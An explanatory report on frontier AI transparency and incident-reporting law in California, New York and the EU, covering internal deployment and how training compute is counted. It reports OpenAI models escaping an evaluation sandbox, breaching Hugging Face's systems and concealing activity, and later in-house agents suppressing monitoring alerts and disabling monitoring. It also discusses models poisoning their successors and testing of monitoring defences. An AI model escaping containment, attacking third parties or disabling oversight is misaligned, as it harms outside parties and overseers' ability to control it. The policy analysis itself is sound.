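Greenblatt would prefer regular reports, such as one every quarter, or a deadline some weeks after release. The quarterly report would cover an unreleased model if it was clearly more capable than the released ones and staff had used it for longer than a set period. The company could delay publication by a few months to protect its plans.

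The weakness of reporting on a regular schedule is that, between reports, outsiders must use an older model's results as evidence about a newer one. Greenblatt accepts this as long as progress is fairly gradual and companies' precautions include some safety margin, ideally enough to cover any model they have a reasonable chance of training in the next six months.

Suppose a company files a report on 31 March, when its best model can find software flaws but needs an expert's help to exploit them. On 10 April a round of reinforcement learning produces a model that can break into well-defended networks by itself, and engineers start using it on 15 April. The next report is due 76 days later, on 30 June. The wait does little harm if the precautions in the March report allowed for a model this capable. Otherwise, staff spend those 76 days using a model that the precautions cannot handle, and no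 outsider knows. If publication is delayed, the public might not find out until the autumn.

Gradual gains in capability are harder to date than a sudden jump. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a model in January and then fine-tunes it every day in February. By March the model may be far more capable, but if the company judges each change to be immaterial, it does not have to report until the quarter ends.

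*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A company would report after any significant change in its internal use of models or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. In the example, it would have to report in mid-April, while the 90-day limit would cover the gradual improvement that Kwon and Casper describe. Charnock and colleagues admit that significant changes may be frequent and that companies might rush their reports, which is also Greenblatt's complaint. But the pressure to rush is worst when a company must report before it can go ahead. If the company could start using the model on 15 April and had only to file a one-page notice by the end of the month, it would have little to rush, and the full analysis could wait until June.

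Greenblatt's argument is therefore a reason not to make release the deadline, but it doesn't show that the start of training would be a better one. A quarterly report is still an early-stage duty. The EU's notice does depend on a training plan, but the notice is so short that a company could hardly write it badly for lack of time.

### Benefits, burden and risks

Belfield expects the burden to be light because a frontier training run is already long, expensive and heavily planned, and documenting it would take a small fraction of the money and time. The state laws also largely codify what most frontier developers were already doing voluntarily, as Lawfare observes of their safety frameworks. The laws therefore add less cost, but they also add less benefit unless a company would otherwise have stopped publishing.

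Keeping records may even save careful developers more money than it costs. Kierans and colleagues note that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although many tugboats had none. A developer with good records can show that its precautions were reasonable. But a careless developer's records could help a plaintiff prove that it knew of a danger and ignored it.

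Disclosure can also do damage by revealing a company's costs and likely release date to competitors, and its security weaknesses to attackers. Belfield proposes publishing a limited version and giving the rest to trusted bodies such as the home government. METR concedes that keeping a model's existence secret offers some protection, whereas Bommasani and colleagues cite computer security to argue the opposite about secrecy. Their argument fits released software best, because attackers can probe it and will find its flaws anyway. They cannot probe a model they have never heard of, so announcing it publicly at an early stage does remove some protection.

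Charnock and colleagues raise two further risks. If rivals learn that one company has moved much of its compute to in-house research, they could feel pressure to do the same. And a company that must publish its findings may choose to investigate less thoroughly. Confidential reporting helps with both, though a company may fear a regulator's reaction as much as the public's. Requiring the tests as well as the disclosure would address the second risk more reliably, but such a law would go beyond transparency.

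Bommasani and colleagues weigh these costs against the value of evidence for later rules. Developers hold much of the information legislators need to resolve the evidence dilemma that shaped SB 53. Once disclosed, that information can support stricter rules or show that they are unnecessary.

The California report cites the tobacco industry and ExxonMobil as examples of what happens without such a duty. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they told the public that the science was uncertain. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of the same motives, and some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies publish far more about their risks than those companies did. Both cases also concern products already on sale,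 so they are good evidence for making companies disclose what they know but weaker evidence for making them do it before release.

Early reports could, however, include dated forecasts, which release reports cannot. If developers had to record before each training run what they expected it to produce, officials could compare the forecasts with the results. Within a few years, officials would know how far to trust such forecasts, which would help to settle the dispute about prediction.

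The argument for disclosure assumes that the reports are true. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) identifies an enforcement gap between what companies must disclose and the means of ensuring that their disclosures are accurate. False reports would be worse than none if legislators based later rules on them.

Early rules may also entrench poor measures of risk. Training compute is easy to estimate in advance, but Bommasani and colleagues list several reasons to distrust it as a measure of risk. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. Developers increasingly spend compute on running a model instead of training it. Training compute also doesn't measure how many people will use the model or for what.

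Bommasani and colleagues use the internet to show how long a poor early choice can last. Its designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's worm compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day, and the underlying weaknesses persisted as the network became commercial. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should act while a technology is young. But a statute passed early may be just as hard to replace. To guard against this, they propose using compute only as a first filter and letting officials change the measure as well as the threshold. The EU AI Act partly does this, since the Commission can also consider benchmark results and the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models below the threshold.

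### Which premises hold

The premise that a model can do harm before release is strong, and the OpenAI incidents have strengthened it, although nobody knows what share of total risk arises in-house. The case against relying on release deadlines is also strong, and it supports regular reports and short notices more than it supports a long report before training.

Developers have the relevant information about compute, dates and security. It is still disputed whether they can say anything reliable about capability, and whether lead time helps anyone who needs to know what a model will do. Lead time is useful for testing and security if agencies have the staff to use it.

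Whether disclosure does more good than harm depends on what the law requires. A confidential notice of compute and dates costs so little that even a modest gain in preparation justifies it. The case for compulsory capability forecasts is weaker until there is evidence that officials can check them and that requiring them does not make companies test less.

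## Models used only inside the company

GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in 2023, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research. California now requires a confidential summary of certain risks for such periods of internal use. The European Union may require much more, but lawyers disagree about whether its rules apply to a model that no customer can use.

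### What counts as internal use

Internal use means a developer using its own model for work, such as writing code or running experiments. Testing means staff running the model to find out what it can do or how it behaves. Release means giving the model to someone outside the company. When a case is unclear, the best guide is what happens to the model's output.

Engineers who give a research prototype a thousand programming problems, score the answers and delete them are testing it. But if one of them merges an answer into the software that trains the next model, the company has begun to use the prototype, even if it still calls the work an evaluation.

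A coding model that all staff use is the clearest case of internal use, and it still counts if the company also sells the model. Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment to cover any model that performs "privileged tasks" for its developer, which include AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure. Their definition includes a publicly available model that rewrites the training code, but not one that only drafts the staff newsletter. Other researchers limit the term to models that only the developer can access.

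A preview given to even one partner is a release, because someone outside the company has the model, but the laws don't always count it as one. SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes access that a developer gives a third party mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The developer therefore doesn't have to publish California's transparency report when a security firm tests the preview, but does when a bank uses it to check its own software. The EU AI Act covers models supplied on the Union market, so a preview for a partner in Ohio would not count, but one for a partner in Lyon probably would.

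These distinctions classify work by its purpose, which doesn't determine how dangerous it is. A model under test often has fewer safeguards than one that staff use every day, because the testers want to see what it can do without them. SB 53 does not define "internal use", so a developer could argue that a duty that mentions only internal use does not cover evaluations, even risky ones.

### California's periodic summaries

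SB 53 addresses internal use through two documents, one of which is the public safety framework. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the framework must describe the risk assessments and precautions that apply before the company releases a frontier model or uses it extensively in-house, and explain why the company thinks they are adequate. It must also address the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. The law does not specify how many employees or hours make in-house use "extensive".

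The other document goes only to the state. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" arising from the company's use of its own frontier models. The office's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* quotes the statute. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies and communicates to the office in writing. That wording gives the office no power to approve the schedule. A developer that chose to report once a year would probably have to defend that choice only if the attorney general took it to court.

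The duty requires the developer to send the office only a summary of its assessment, not the assessment itself or the test results behind it. The summary need only cover catastrophic risk, which SB 53 sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, so it could omit a model that keeps deleting colleagues' work. The provision doesn't list required contents, and the developer need not say which models staff are using, when they started, what the models work on or how long they run without supervision. A developer could probably comply with a single page that outlines its method and reports that the risk was low.

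The words "any assessment" leave another gap, since a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The developer must follow its published framework for assessing these risks, which partly closes the gap, but it can commit to only light assessment in that framework. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a developer has a reason to assess less if the law sets no minimum.

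The public cannot see the summaries. Late amendments to the bill made them confidential and removed internal-use assessments from what developers must publish, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. Legislators also lack information about compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

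New York will require similar summaries from 1 January 2027. Charnock and colleagues describe these as quarterly and also confidential.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers a model that its developer never sells

The Commission has a good case that the Act applies, even before release, to a model the developer intends to sell in Europe. That case is harder to make for a model the developer intends to keep for itself, and the Act's text supports arguments on both sides.

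The case against covering internal models starts from Article 2(1)(a), which distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose models. A model is, roughly, the trained weights. A system combines a model with the software that lets people use it and lets it act. The Act applies to providers that place either on the market, and to providers that put systems into service. "Putting into service" can include a company's own use, but the article doesn't apply the phrase to models. Recital 97, in the preamble, seems to confirm that the legislators intended this difference. Under the recital, the duties for models "should apply once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market". They should not apply to a company's own model used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

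Pistillo sets out several routes to the opposite conclusion, of which the most persuasive has four steps:

1. Employees seldom use a bare model. To write and run code it needs tools, permissions and an interface, and with those it is part of an AI system.
2. A company that supplies this system to its own staff puts it into service, because Article 3(11) includes supply "for own use in the Union".
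3. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, although no customer has seen the model.

Pistillo adds that the alternative would be odd, because the Act would cover an in-house system that runs on a narrow, weaker model but exempt one that runs on the company's most capable model.

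The argument is weakest at step 3. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and Pistillo applies this rule elsewhere to reject a reading of recital 109 that would widen the research exemption. The Act's articles define "placing on the market" as a first supply on the Union market in the course of commercial activity. Giving a tool to one's own engineers does not obviously fit that definition, so the argument depends mostly on the recital.

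Step 2 also needs a connection with Europe. A company whose staff and computers are all in California does not use its system "in the Union". But Pistillo argues that the Act also applies to organisations in the Union that use an AI system, and to systems abroad whose output somebody uses in the Union. If colleagues in Paris built on results from an in-house research system in San Francisco, the Act could apply to that system. Large American developers with European offices would find it hard to rule this out.

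The exclusion for "purely internal processes" may help the Commission more than developers. If only inessential processes are exempt, essential ones are presumably covered, and the Commission's guidelines agree. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include some use for internal processes. A model that sorts customers' complaints would easily count. If a model writes training code for the next commercial product, the developer could argue that the model isn't essential because its engineers could do the work without it, only more slowly. That argument becomes less convincing as engineers hand over more of the work.

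A developer might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company specifically builds and deploys for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow, because research is not the "sole" purpose of a general-purpose model that also does product work, and because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. To distinguish the two kinds of research, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH counts research as scientific when it takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of the substance a year, and treats scaling up production in a pilot plant as product research. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study how deception arises would be exempt, but a system that makes better use of chips for the next training run would not.

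Pistillo concedes that the analogy is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and a basic discovery about how models learn may be used in a product a year later.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. The advice is sound, but it doesn't establish a clear legal duty. The case that such a model is covered is reasonably good when staff in Europe use it to build commercial products, but depends on a generous reading of a recital when the model never leaves an American laboratory.

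If a model reaches the market, the AI Office learns something about its internal use afterwards, because the Code of Practice requires the model report to describe how the company has used the model, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

### What a fuller disclosure would contain

Neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies in any detail what a developer should report about internal use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock and colleagues try to fill this gap with questions in four categories.

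| Category | Main items | Main risks of disclosure | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the models relate to released ones; where they are much more capable; scores on tests of AI research and engineering; their share of the company's in-house computation | Rivals learn about research strategy or a new training run | Tell regulators first and publish later; give rounded or relative figures |
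| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they run without human steering; what share of changes to the training software a human expert reviews | Rivals copy working methods; critics object to high autonomy | Publish an outline; give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards; how staff have tried to defeat them; scores on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor the model | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to get past the safeguards | Publish training methods; share details of safeguards through secure channels |
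| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; which behaviour staff watch for and how they would respond; how often the company reviews its rules | Embarrassment; less searching self-examination; companies excuse weak rules by pointing to a rival's weaker ones | Confidential review by outsiders |

The question about in-house computation is included because training compute only partly determines what a model can do. A developer can get better results from the same model by letting it work longer on each problem. If a company moves much of its computing capacity from serving customers to running models for its own research, outsiders can infer that those models have become more useful and that the company is automating its research faster.

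People worry most that a flawed or compromised internal model could corrupt its successor. A model that helps build the next one can insert weaknesses into the code or poison the training data. The usage questions bear most directly on this risk. Knowing what share of the changes human experts review gives readers some idea of how likely someone is to notice the problem.

But the percentage of changes reviewed can mislead. Suppose one company's models propose 10,000 changes a week and experts review 95% of them, while a rival's models propose 1,000 and experts review 80%. The first company has the higher percentage but lets through 500 unreviewed changes a week, compared with its rival's 200. These figures also don't measure how carefully the experts reviewed the changes. A useful disclosure would include the number of changes and the method of review, and Charnock and colleagues do ask for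 the method.

Safety mitigations include training methods that shape a model's behaviour and safeguards that catch violations. Publishing the training methods reveals little sensitive information. Publishing the exact design of a monitoring system could help someone defeat it, but outsiders who see the design can also improve it. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities. His findings support showing such details to a trusted tester, but do little to justify posting them online.

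Confidentiality helps a company less if its practices are bad. Charnock and colleagues admit that it can spare the company public embarrassment but can't stop a regulator from being alarmed. They think the company still benefits, because it can fix a problem before it becomes an incident. A careful company may well agree, but a careless one has the most to lose from answering honestly, which is a reason to make the questions compulsory.

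If companies will not answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would put four items first:

- which worrying behaviour the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- which safety mitigations are in place
- what share of changes to the training software a human expert reviews, and by what method

California's framework requirement already touches on mitigations. The periodic summary need not include any of the four.

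One proposal would put information about internal models in a periodic report separate from the system card, with a redacted public version and a fuller private one. To keep the work manageable, it cites another proposal that would tie updates to the company's safety case, which is a structured argument that a given use of a model is safe. The company would write a long report when a new capability undermined that argument, and otherwise a short one confirming that it still held. The difficulty is that the company judges whether its own argument has failed.

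In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose AI's role in building new models. This disclosure overlaps with the usage category. It matters even if the models involved are already on sale, because developers can use a public model for much of the work on an unreleased successor.

### The breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role".

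OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing some days after Hugging Face had stopped it, and said so publicly on 21 July. METR and Redwood Research published an outside review in late August. OpenAI had limited their review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier signs, and they had agreed not to examine how well the company investigated or fixed its security failures.

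The breach happened during testing, so a developer could argue that even the summary of risks from "internal use" that California requires did not have to cover it. Only the rules on incidents could have created a legal duty to tell the authorities.

### Which incidents developers must report

Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. The EU uses the term "serious incident" and defines it by the harm that results.

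| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control of a model; catastrophic harm; certain deception of the developer by a model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same incidents | 72 hours | No, from 1 January 2027 |
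| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the incident | Yes, though fines became possible only on 2 August |

**California.** No deaths or injuries from the breach were reported, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves deception, the only category that does not require harm. The incident is reportable only if a frontier model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must also have done this "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

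In July there was little evidence that the models had been deceptive. They had got past restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena noted that public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to hide it. The outside review in August reported that the models had concealed some of their activity, so this condition is easier to meet than it first appeared.

Journalists and lawyers read the exception for evaluations differently. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats it as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the condition is arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability in a controlled setting, and as far as they knew nobody had planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the statute better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, which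 a hacking test isn't designed to elicit.

The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena argue that greater hacking ability raises the possible consequences of a model's actions, but so do most improvements in AI, and limited financial damage is far less serious than mass casualties. Those who think the condition is met can point to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen. The breach looks like an example of both. But the law requires evidence that catastrophic harm has become materially more likely, and one contained intrusion is weak evidence of that.

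The state concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report. At the Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law is not intended to make AI companies report all cybersecurity incidents. Neither Snow nor the spokesperson said which condition for reporting was not met, and Snow spoke before the outside reviewers published their evidence of concealment.

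The legislature chose this narrow scope. According to the California State Assembly analysis, late amendments limited some incident categories to events that cause harm. Without the requirement of death or injury, the loss-of-control category would probably have covered the breach.

A later discovery at OpenAI fits the deception category better. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the company reported in early October that agents deployed in-house had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If that happened in ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply, but the state would still have to find deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI sent California a report, because *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's Public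 Records Act.

Even a mandatory report would have given the state little information. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. OpenAI's voluntary announcement contained more. The state laws also do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticises this omission.

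Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that the law requires a report only if a model has already deceived its developer or become more dangerous, which officials often need an investigation to establish. They would make theft of a model or loss of control reportable even if no harm resulted, with a brief notice first and a full account once the company has dealt with the problem. A wider definition would give the emergency office more trivial reports to sort, but the reports are so short that the extra work seems modest. Ziosi also concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

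**New York.** The RAISE Act was not yet in force, but its definition matches California's, so it would probably have produced the same answer. Its reporting deadline is shorter. If the breach had qualified, and counting from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 24 July and California's 15 days on 5 August. Both deadlines run from discovery, so they would have fallen earlier if OpenAI discovered the incident before announcing it, and a company with poor monitoring has more time after an incident to report it.

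**The European Union.** Article 55 of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". In its template for these reports, the Commission makes clear that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI had to report the breach only if the harm was serious enough and the Act covered the models.

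Whether the harm meets the Act's definition is debatable. Nobody died, and a repository of AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. Access to personal data might have breached duties that protect fundamental rights, but in July it was unclear whether the models had reached any. Damage to servers and the cost of repairs might amount to serious harm to property. The case for reporting is stronger under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. The Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it becomes aware that its model was involved. Counted from OpenAI's announcement, the deadline would have been 26 July.

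Several models took part, and the Act may not cover them all. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, the duty to report serious incidents applied to it, wherever OpenAI was running it. Whether the duty applied to the internal-only research model depends on whether the Act covers models that a developer never sells, which is disputed, and on whether the exclusion for testing before a model enters use applies. Even Pistillo, who argues for covering internal use, thinks that testing before internal use is arguably outside the Act.

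Commentators therefore differ in how confident they are that the Act applies. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider the July breach reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Andrš focuses on the unreleased model and concludes only that the Act may apply to it. These positions are compatible. A breach involving only an unreleased model would be much harder to bring within the Act, although it might be more dangerous.

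OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office, so the Commission did not have to argue about whether OpenAI was legally required to do so. That question remains open for the next company.

### OpenAI's request and California's lawsuit

OpenAI responded in August by calling for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI had previously opposed the law.

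Compulsory monitoring would address a weakness, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Monitoring alone, however, would not have made the July breach reportable. OpenAI had already noticed irregular activity in May. A duty to monitor would have required it to keep watching, but it would still have had to tell the state only about events that met the existing definition of a critical safety incident. The legislature would also have to widen that definition to make such a breach reportable.

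The attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. According to Boone, Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance under state law and wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that he described the breach as one of "80 known incidents".

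OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the breach. The court has not yet decided whether Bonta's allegations are true.

The claims that Boone describes rest on nuisance and deception, not on a failure to report an incident under SB 53. A company can therefore be sued over an event that it had no duty to report to the state. SB 53 could still matter because it also penalises developers that break their own frameworks. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had already complained that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised.

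Bonta also alleges that nobody outside OpenAI knows the full extent of its violations, because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". If the case goes ahead, his lawyers can demand internal records and question employees under oath. They could then learn when OpenAI first understood what its models were doing. OpenAI would not have had to disclose this in its periodic summaries or in an incident report.

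## Counting and forecasting training compute

The EU's notice and California's framework duty both depend on training compute, which a developer can work out before it has a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives two further reasons for using it. Compute costs money, so a threshold applies to companies that can afford to comply. A cloud provider could also check the figure without seeing the model's design.

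Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because it poorly predicts performance on particular tasks. Erben and colleagues still consider it the best measure available before a model exists.

### Two ways to estimate it

The European Commission's guidelines let providers choose their own method and describe two. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, and H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the chips achieve. It is usually between 20% and 60% in language-model training, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

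The second method starts from the model's architecture. For a large dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, which are mostly the model's weights, and D is the number of training tokens (words or word fragments). The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to predict the token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the weights.

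Both formulas are easy to misapply. A chip's peak speed roughly doubles when it calculates with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and the EU counts every operation equally whatever its precision. A developer that trained in 8-bit but used the 16-bit peak speed would report about half the true figure. The architecture formula overstates compute for mixture-of-experts models if it counts all their parameters, because these models use only some of them on each token. Erben and colleagues would count only the active ones. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, would need 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP for 15 trillion tokens. Counting all its parameters would give 9 × 10^25, which is twenty times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

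The guidelines require an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. The provider must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. For 23 models with enough published detail to apply both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so the choice of method can change the estimate by about as much as the permitted error. Erben and colleagues wanted providers to report both estimates. The Commission asks for only one, but a careful developer would calculate both anyway, because comparing them takes little effort and a large gap suggests a mistake.

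The margin of error matters most near the threshold. With a 30% error either way, a model whose estimated compute is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could actually be above or below 10^25. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 does not yet owe a notice, but it has to keep tracking its total compute.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

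C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is well above the EU threshold and about a third of California's 10^26. With the 30% margin, the true figure lies between 2.5 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25, and that whole range is above the EU threshold and below California's.

The developer has 16,384 chips, as many as Meta used for its similar-sized Llama 3.1 405B. Each has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs:

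16,384 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At that speed the run takes about 5.6 million seconds, or 64 days, and passes 10^25 FLOP on day 18. If utilisation turned out to be 30%, the run would take 86 days and pass the threshold on day 24, but total compute would stay the same. The developer can therefore forecast total compute more reliably than the dates.

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the two weeks for giving notice start when the provider knows that the model will pass the threshold, if that comes before the model passes it. If this developer settles its plan ten days before training starts, its notice is due on day 5. If the two weeks ran from the crossing on day 18, the notice would not be due until day 32, halfway through the run.

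It is harder to say when a developer "knows" that its model will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues describe the developer's estimate as improving gradually. Three to twelve months before training, the developer has a rough parameter count and a limit on its compute. Small-scale experiments two to six weeks before training make the estimate more reliable, and the developer commits its resources in the last two weeks. Erben and colleagues would treat the developer as knowing from that commitment. Under the guidelines, however, it is enough that the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold, which could be earlier.

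The developer of a very large model could know much earlier that it will cross the EU threshold. If the developer in the example halved the number of parameters, the run would still take 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP could overestimate its compute by a factor of ten and still exceed the threshold, so it would struggle to argue that it did not know until the final week.

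### Keeping a running total

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 prescribes a system for tracking compute over a model's life, but a large developer with many teams would need at least four things.

A register of training runs should record each run's planned compute, the compute used so far and the checkpoint the run started from. Without the checkpoint, staff cannot trace the earlier runs a model builds on and add up the total compute used to train it.

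To fill in the register, the developer also needs cluster logs for each job showing the type and number of chips, the hours, the number format and the utilisation achieved. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of logs for every chip. If two jobs share a chip, its utilisation figure does not show how much each one used. The simplest solution is to keep training jobs on separate chips.

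The developer also needs a rule for counting compute when several models share a base model. Suppose it pretrains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then spends 1.5 × 10^24 turning one copy into a coding model and the same amount turning another into a chat model. Each finished model took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one pretraining run as the same model, which suggests using the total. But under the same guidelines, providers should count the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the coding work contributed nothing to the chat model. The developer should choose a rule in advance and write it down, and in a case this close it would be safer to notify.

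The system should raise an alert before the total reaches the threshold. For the EU, 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP is a sensible alert level, because above it the true total could exceed 10^25 if it is 30% higher than the estimate. The alert should count compute from approved plans as well as completed work. If a team gets permission in March for a round of reinforcement learning that will take the model past 10^25 in June, the two-week notification period starts in March.

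### What counts towards the total

The guidelines' general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. SB 53 is much less detailed and does not deal separately with most of the cases below. New York and Illinois followed California's approach closely, so developers there will probably face the same gaps.

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
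| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Not specified |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not specified |
| Training the larger "teacher" model used in distillation | Need not count | Not specified |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges | Counts for every model merged | Not specified |
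| Training a reward model, which scores another model's answers | Need not count | Not specified |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Need not count | Not specified |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | Need not count | Not specified |

The rule that discarded samples count can greatly increase the total for reinforcement learning. In the guidelines' example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If all the samples are the same length, generating them takes 200 units of compute and training on the chosen ten takes 60. A developer that counted only training would leave out more than three-quarters of the total.

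Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained by having it play Go against itself, needed about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, a ratio of about 540 to 1.

If a developer abandons a training run and discards the weights, the compute need not count, even if the staff learned from it. If the developer instead resumes from an earlier checkpoint, all the compute up to that checkpoint counts. The compute spent on the lost work after the checkpoint probably does not count, because that work left nothing in the finished model, but the hardware formula will include it unless the developer subtracts it.

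In distillation, a smaller "student" model is trained on a teacher model's output. The student's total need not include the compute used to train the teacher, but if the output stays private, the compute used to generate it probably counts as synthetic data generation. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the worked example generates two trillion tokens of training text, which takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on 20 trillion tokens, including that text, takes another 3.6 × 10^24. The student's total is then 5.2 × 10^24, about half the EU threshold, although training the teacher took 3.6 × 10^25. If the developer keeps the teacher in-house and sells only the student, it owes no notice for the student, and whether it owes one for the teacher depends on the unsettled question of internal use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation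 among the ways to get round a compute threshold.

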